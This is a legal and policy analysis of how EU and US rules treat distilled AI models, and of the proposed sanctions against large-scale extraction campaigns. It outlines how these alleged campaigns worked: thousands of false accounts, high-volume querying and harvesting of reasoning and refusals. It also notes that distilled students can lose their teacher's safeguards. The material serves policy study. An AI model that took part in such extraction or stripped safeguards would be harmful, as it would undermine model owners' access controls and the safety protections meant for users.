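The AI Act's introductory notes count synthetic data generation as part of training, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is material generated by a model, including a teacher's answers. A student's training total therefore includes the operations used to generate those answers as well as the operations used to train on them.

If T has ten times as many weights as the heavy student, the student's total is 7×10^24, which is below 10^25. The heavy student would exceed 10^25 if T had more than about 17.5 times as many weights as the student, and the light student would exceed it only if that ratio were about 140.

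A teacher's size is a weak indicator of how dangerous its student is, but the count at least rises with the amount of text the teacher generates, unlike a rule that adds all of the teacher's training compute. The Commission's draft guidelines supported counting the teacher models used for distillation, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). The final guidelines do not add the teacher's training. If they did, T's 2×10^26 operations would put both students far above the systemic-risk threshold, as the US export rule would have done for the heavy student.

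*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports counting teacher models but would exclude openly available resources. That exclusion makes more sense for measuring what a developer spent than for measuring risk, since a student model learns the same things from the same answers whether or not the teacher's weights are public.

Some companies wanted the Commission to ignore synthetic data altogether. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, argued that developers seldom use everything they generate, so the computation spent on generating data is not directly connected to the data a model finally trains on. The objection has some force when a developer generates ten answers and keeps one, but less when a distiller trains on nearly everything it collects. To count that computation, however, a distiller of a closed model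 would have to estimate how many operations the teacher used to answer its queries.

The Commission's one way to cover a dangerous student below the threshold is to designate it as posing systemic risk. It can do this for any general-purpose model, using criteria that include the model's abilities, size and number of users. This is closer to a similarity test and could also cover the independent model, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

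### Relying on another model's risk assessment

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter explains how signatories should assess systemic-risk models, and reduces the work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Mainly, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

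The older model must qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally it must have gone through the full assessment, its developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The developer of the new model must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know this about its own models.

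The developer then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably expect it to cause harm in a materially different way.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
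3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

A distilled model will often meet the benchmark condition easily, because it is usually less capable than its teacher. The safeguards condition is harder to meet, because a student can lose its teacher's refusals. A developer aware of this should test the student's refusals before claiming that the student is similarly safe. But the condition depends partly on what the developer knows, so a developer that never looked for lost refusals might wrongly conclude that there were none.

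An outsider could rarely use this rule for a student of T, because it has T's answers but lacks the detailed knowledge of T's design and safeguards that the Code requires. A company that distilled T through false accounts therefore could not use T's safety record to reduce its own testing. T's owner could use the rule if it compared the student directly with T.

The clearance can also expire. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the assessment it skipped. For example, if researchers discovered that T can help design a pathogen, the owner would have to reconsider every student it had cleared by comparison with T, so it needs to keep a record of those models.

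The rule affects the two example students only if they pass 10^25 operations or the Commission designates them. It matters more for a larger student, such as one that T's owner trained with 3×10^25 operations to sell as a cheaper version of T.

### What developers do with their own small models

Companies faced the same choice before these laws took effect, and their frameworks mostly ask whether a new model is more capable than one already assessed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applied to distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability, but did not single out other distilled models for a full assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", the amount of training adjusted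 for improvements in method. A student weaker than its teacher would rarely have met that test.

A smaller model can also face fewer restrictions than a larger one. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under lighter safeguards than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it judged Haiku less able to help someone build a weapon. The company based this on Haiku's own test results, rather than applying Sonnet's stricter safeguards or relying on Sonnet's clearance.

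Checking only for gains in ability is reasonable when the main danger is a new skill. It is less suitable for distillation, because the student model can have fewer skills but weaker refusals. The EU Code is better because it covers safeguards as well as benchmark scores.

Under the California and New York laws, a large frontier developer can face a penalty if it breaks its own published framework. The maximum in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that promised to test every distilled version of a frontier model might therefore create an enforceable duty that the legislature decided not to impose. But both laws require frameworks only for frontier models, so a company could leave small distilled models out of its framework.

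### The five models under each law

The table assumes that each model is available in New York and the EU, and that the students' makers started from random weights.

| Model | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Frontier model | Frontier model | Systemic-risk model, with T's owner as provider |
| Fine-tune | Frontier model | Frontier model, but an outside fine-tuner is probably not a "frontier developer" | An outsider becomes the provider above about 6.7×10^25 added operations |
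| Heavy student | Frontier model if its abilities are similar to T's | Not a frontier model | General-purpose model; systemic risk only if writing T's answers brings the count above 10^25 |
| Light student | Same as the heavy student | Not a frontier model | General-purpose model, probably below 10^25 |
| Independent model | Frontier model only if it passed 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier model only if it passed 10^26 operations | Depends on its own compute, unless the Commission designates it |

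Only the original RAISE Act treated a student model differently because of its teacher, and even that act placed no duties on an outside maker that had spent $6 million. If T's owner had made the heavy student, the original act would have required a safety protocol for it. Under the amended act, the owner can probably release the same student without one. In Europe, the owner must provide basic documentation, and whether it must also assess systemic risk may depend on how many weights T has.

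None of these laws automatically extends T's clearance to the heavy student. The EU Code comes closest, but it requires a comparison of the two models for each risk. A legislature that wanted to restore New York's clause could use the same approach. It could presume that a student of a regulated model needs an assessment, and let the student's maker shorten that assessment with evidence from the student itself.

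## The extraction campaigns of 2025 and 2026 and the sanctions proposed in reply

American AI companies, and later the US government, have accused several Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale without permission. Most of the remedies Washington has proposed depend on a company's conduct, unlike the thresholds in safety laws that depend on compute.

### What the companies and the government allege

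OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek is the oldest. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party also concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In February 2026 OpenAI told that committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, Computer Weekly reports.

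Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which it says used about 24,000 false accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly sought | Anthropic's stated basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
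| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 false accounts in six weeks. These figures come from *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026), which is mainly about Moonshot. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew. Fable had only recently come out, so if Kratsios is right, Moonshot presumably used its answers late in K3's training. They could still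 have mattered, since a small amount of a teacher model's text can have a large effect.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the six had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 4.3 billion tokens, so a few billion can be plenty for one company, though less so when divided among six.

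### The replies, and how good the evidence is

China's government gave its clearest known answer in private talks in Chengdu in July. US officials warned Chinese regulators there that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot did not respond to Johnson's request for comment before his article appeared. DeepSeek had earlier denied that R1 depended on rivals' output, but that denial did not cover the accusations about Claude.

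The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence of the campaigns comes mostly from the companies that complain about them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, supports export controls against China, and has not published its logs, though it says other companies in the industry confirmed some of its findings. The most telling detail Anthropic reports is that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would do this, but a company testing a competitor's products might too.

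Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence of training than logs, which show only access. Reuters found a November 2024 paper in which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training material for smaller Qwen models. But these papers do not show that anyone used false accounts, and they describe much smaller projects than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

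Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory's work.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios signed memorandum NSTM-4. ASIS International quotes him as saying that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, and developing good practice for defending against these campaigns. The administration will also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum does not specify any.

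*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, criticises this vagueness and objects that the memorandum ignores the link between distillation and chips, which a company needs to train on the answers it has collected. The November 2026 rule on overseas computing has since addressed part of the second objection, but it restricts Chinese companies whether or not they distil anything. The memorandum accepts that distillation has legitimate uses and places no restriction on student models.

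### How H.R. 8283 defines an attack

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would go further. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
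- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model to train or improve another one.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their pattern, coordination between accounts, or how their timing fits another model's development. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack.

The definition sets no minimum number of queries and does not require the student to resemble its teacher. A company that collected answers through false accounts and trained a useless model on them would have carried out an attack. Unlike under the older rules, nobody would have to measure the teacher's share of the training data or decide whether two models have similar capabilities. Officials would still have to show what the queries were for.

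The bill would protect a teacher model only if its owner is American, so a French company's model would not be covered. The sanctions apply only to foreign persons and companies. xAI, an American company, could therefore not be sanctioned even if its distillation of OpenAI's models had broken OpenAI's terms. A foreign company can qualify for sanctions because it has its headquarters in China or Russia, because such a company directs it, or simply because it carried out an attack.

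### The list and the sanctions

The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out attacks or supplied false accounts, and its findings could have three consequences.

First, the government would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and companies that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year.

A committee of officials would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods, software and technology. The vote would also cover affiliates at least half owned by a listed company. The bill would also allow, but not require, the President to block an attacker's property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing in it.

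The bill's time limits make it a weaker response to the campaigns that prompted it. The compulsory Entity List vote covers only attacks after the first assessment. The public list goes back one year from the assessment. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the assessment took the full 180 days, the list would go back to about July 2026, several months after Anthropic's report on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Blocking sanctions have no such limit. The Commerce Department can also already add companies to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that they threaten national security or foreign policy interests, a standard that Just Security describes as fairly low.

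*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the Department had not used that power in response to distillation.

### The bill's path through Congress

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0, after amending it to give the Commerce Department most of the tasks originally assigned to the State Department. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill as a way to close a loophole in the chip controls, because a Chinese company can distil an American model instead of training its own.

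Members of Congress often try to attach smaller proposals to the annual defence bill because it nearly always passes. In June Huizenga offered the text of H.R. 8283, with its definition of an attack unchanged, as an amendment to that bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). An amendment that has been offered becomes part of the bill only if it is adopted. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, largely along party lines, and *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (Picon, 2026) reported that it faced resistance in the Senate. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate version that had only cleared committee.

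A second, milder bill would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Republican and a Democrat announced the bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-weight developers (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that rivals could follow American companies at 5% to 10% of the cost.

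On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a list of AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

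### Whether any consequence follows the model

H.R. 8283 has no provision about the student model itself. It would not require the maker to delete the model or withhold it from publication, and it would place no duty on anyone who downloads it.

The Entity List also restricts what a listed company can receive but not what it gives away. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Zhipu has kept publishing models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that NIST called its newest one the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. Anyone can download the weights, and the committee adds that removing the safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

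Blocking sanctions come closer to restricting the model itself. They would stop Americans from paying a blocked company, hosting its services or signing new licences with it. Just Security warns that they would also raise "hard questions" for American firms whose products rely on Chinese open-weight models. A firm that downloaded a model under the MIT licence owes the maker no money and has no need to contact it again, so the firm could argue that it has no dealings to stop. The law behind these sanctions also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights. The government could avoid a dispute by issuing a general permission for models already in use.

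Other measures do restrict users, based on who developed the model. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). IAPS notes that H.R. 8283 contains no such ban and proposes one covering any model developed by an "entity of concern". Every company headquartered in China would qualify, so an agency would lose access to a Chinese model even if it had been trained without any output from American models, but could still use a student model that an American company had trained on output obtained through false accounts.

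A ban on Chinese-developed models also needs a rule for deciding whether a derivative, such as a version of Kimi K3 fine-tuned by an American company, still counts as Chinese-developed. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. None of the American measures against distillation provides such a rule, although the proposed list of components would at least make buyers aware of the question.

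### The argument over sanctions

Just Security argues for sanctions on the grounds that technical defences cannot deter distillation, because a company that is caught loses little more than some accounts, while the benefit may be large. The proposed sanctions would come in phases. The US government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. It would then ban American cloud companies from selling them computing for training and sanction the individuals responsible. It would impose full blocking sanctions only if the campaigns continued. The aim is to change the companies' behaviour, so the government would state in advance what they must do to have the measures lifted.

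The plan's supporters acknowledge that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and that companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A more basic problem is that published models spread. Just Security cites research that other Chinese laboratories are adopting the extracted abilities through published techniques and open-weight releases, which controls on named companies "cannot easily reach".

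Michelle Lopes Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it first. She argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that the bill's definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and can forbid harmless conduct. She would require deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities.

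Her objection is strong. Under the bill as written, a student in Brazil who opens an account in her own name and trains a small model on the answers could count as an attacker if the company's terms forbid it. The company could make the same conduct lawful or sanctionable by editing those terms. Officials would be very unlikely to pursue the student, but a sanctions law should not depend on their restraint. The case for the wider wording is that a large company might distil at scale through genuine accounts, which Maldonado's version would not cover.

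She also worries about the public list, which would probably rest on AI companies' own disclosures or on secret intelligence. She wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name. This request seems modest, since no general error rate exists for attributions from query logs and the bill describes no way for a company to contest its listing.

Sokhansanj would police access to models but not the use of their outputs. The parts of the definition about false credentials and evading blocks therefore fit his approach, but the part about terms that forbid training does not. American AI companies also face several lawsuits that accuse them of training on other people's work without permission.

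IAPS proposes that Congress declare extraction attacks to be connected to trade secret theft, which would allow sanctions under another law. Just Security would rather not start with that law, because courts have not decided whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets.

### Computer fraud law after Van Buren

Prosecutors might be able to use an existing law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Whether distillation qualifies depends largely on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

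Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by misusing access he was allowed to have. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule is enough to bar access or whether a technical barrier is needed.

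A customer who opens an account in their own name and trains a model on the answers probably doesn't commit a crime by breaking a term against training. Like Van Buren, the customer had permission to obtain the information but misused it. A company that returns after a ban is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms did not on its own violate the computer fraud statute, but that Power violated it by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook expressly withdrew permission. That decision came before *Van Buren* but seems consistent with it.

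A company in China that has never had an account falls between these cases. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude there, so the company would have to misstate its identity or location to get an account. If the provider checks identities, a court could treat the gate as closed. If anyone with an email address can register, the restriction looks more like a written rule, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a written rule alone can close the gate.

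According to Just Security, computer fraud charges may fit the campaigns better than trade secret charges because the campaigns used false credentials, but the United States probably could not enforce an indictment against people in China. Maldonado considers existing law inadequate against large, state-linked campaigns. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in 2025 that it should make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service, which would close the gap that *Van Buren* leaves for customers with genuine accounts.

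A conviction could in theory affect the student model too. The Act requires offenders to forfeit property derived from the proceeds of the crime, and a prosecutor could argue that this includes a model trained on the answers. A forfeiture order would apply to the maker's property and would not recall copies others had already downloaded.

### The five models under the bill's test

The table shows whether H.R. 8283 would treat each maker's conduct as an extraction attack, assuming that T's owner is American, T's terms forbid training a competing model, and all five makers are foreign.

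| Model | Owner gave permission | Own account, in breach of the terms | False accounts | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | No | Not possible | Not possible | Probably not |
| Fine-tune | No | Not possible | Not possible | Probably not |
| Heavy student | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable, if its maker queried the stolen copy |
| Light student | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable, for the same reason |
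| Independent model | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The bill would probably not cover stolen weights, which give the closest copies of T, even though its title includes "model theft" and its opening section lists weights among the things that attackers acquire. Its definition refers to "such querying", and someone can copy a file without querying anything. The thief would still face other charges, including theft of trade secrets.

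The heavy and light students get the same result in every column, because the definition has no minimum. If Congress adopted Maldonado's narrower wording, the makers who used their own accounts would no longer count as attackers. Under either version, a maker with permission from T's owner can produce and publish the heavy student without consequence, even if it lacks all of T's safeguards. The independent model's maker also avoids sanctions, however dangerous the model is, for the same reason as under trade secret law.

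### A company that downloads the student

Suppose the heavy student's maker used false accounts and then published the weights, and a company in Ohio builds a customer service tool on them. The Ohio company never queried T, so it is not an attacker, and because it is American it could not be an entity of concern. If the student's maker goes on the Entity List, the company can keep using the weights, though it might need a licence to send the maker restricted software or technology. Blocking sanctions would end any paid support and leave the company to ask the Treasury Department whether it may keep using the model. If the company works for the federal government, it could lose the contract under a ban on Chinese-developed models, whether or not the maker had queried T.

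A foreign laboratory could also train a new model on the published student's answers. The bill defines an attack as extraction from a closed model, and the student is no longer closed, so the bill would not cover this training even though some of T's ability might reach the new model.
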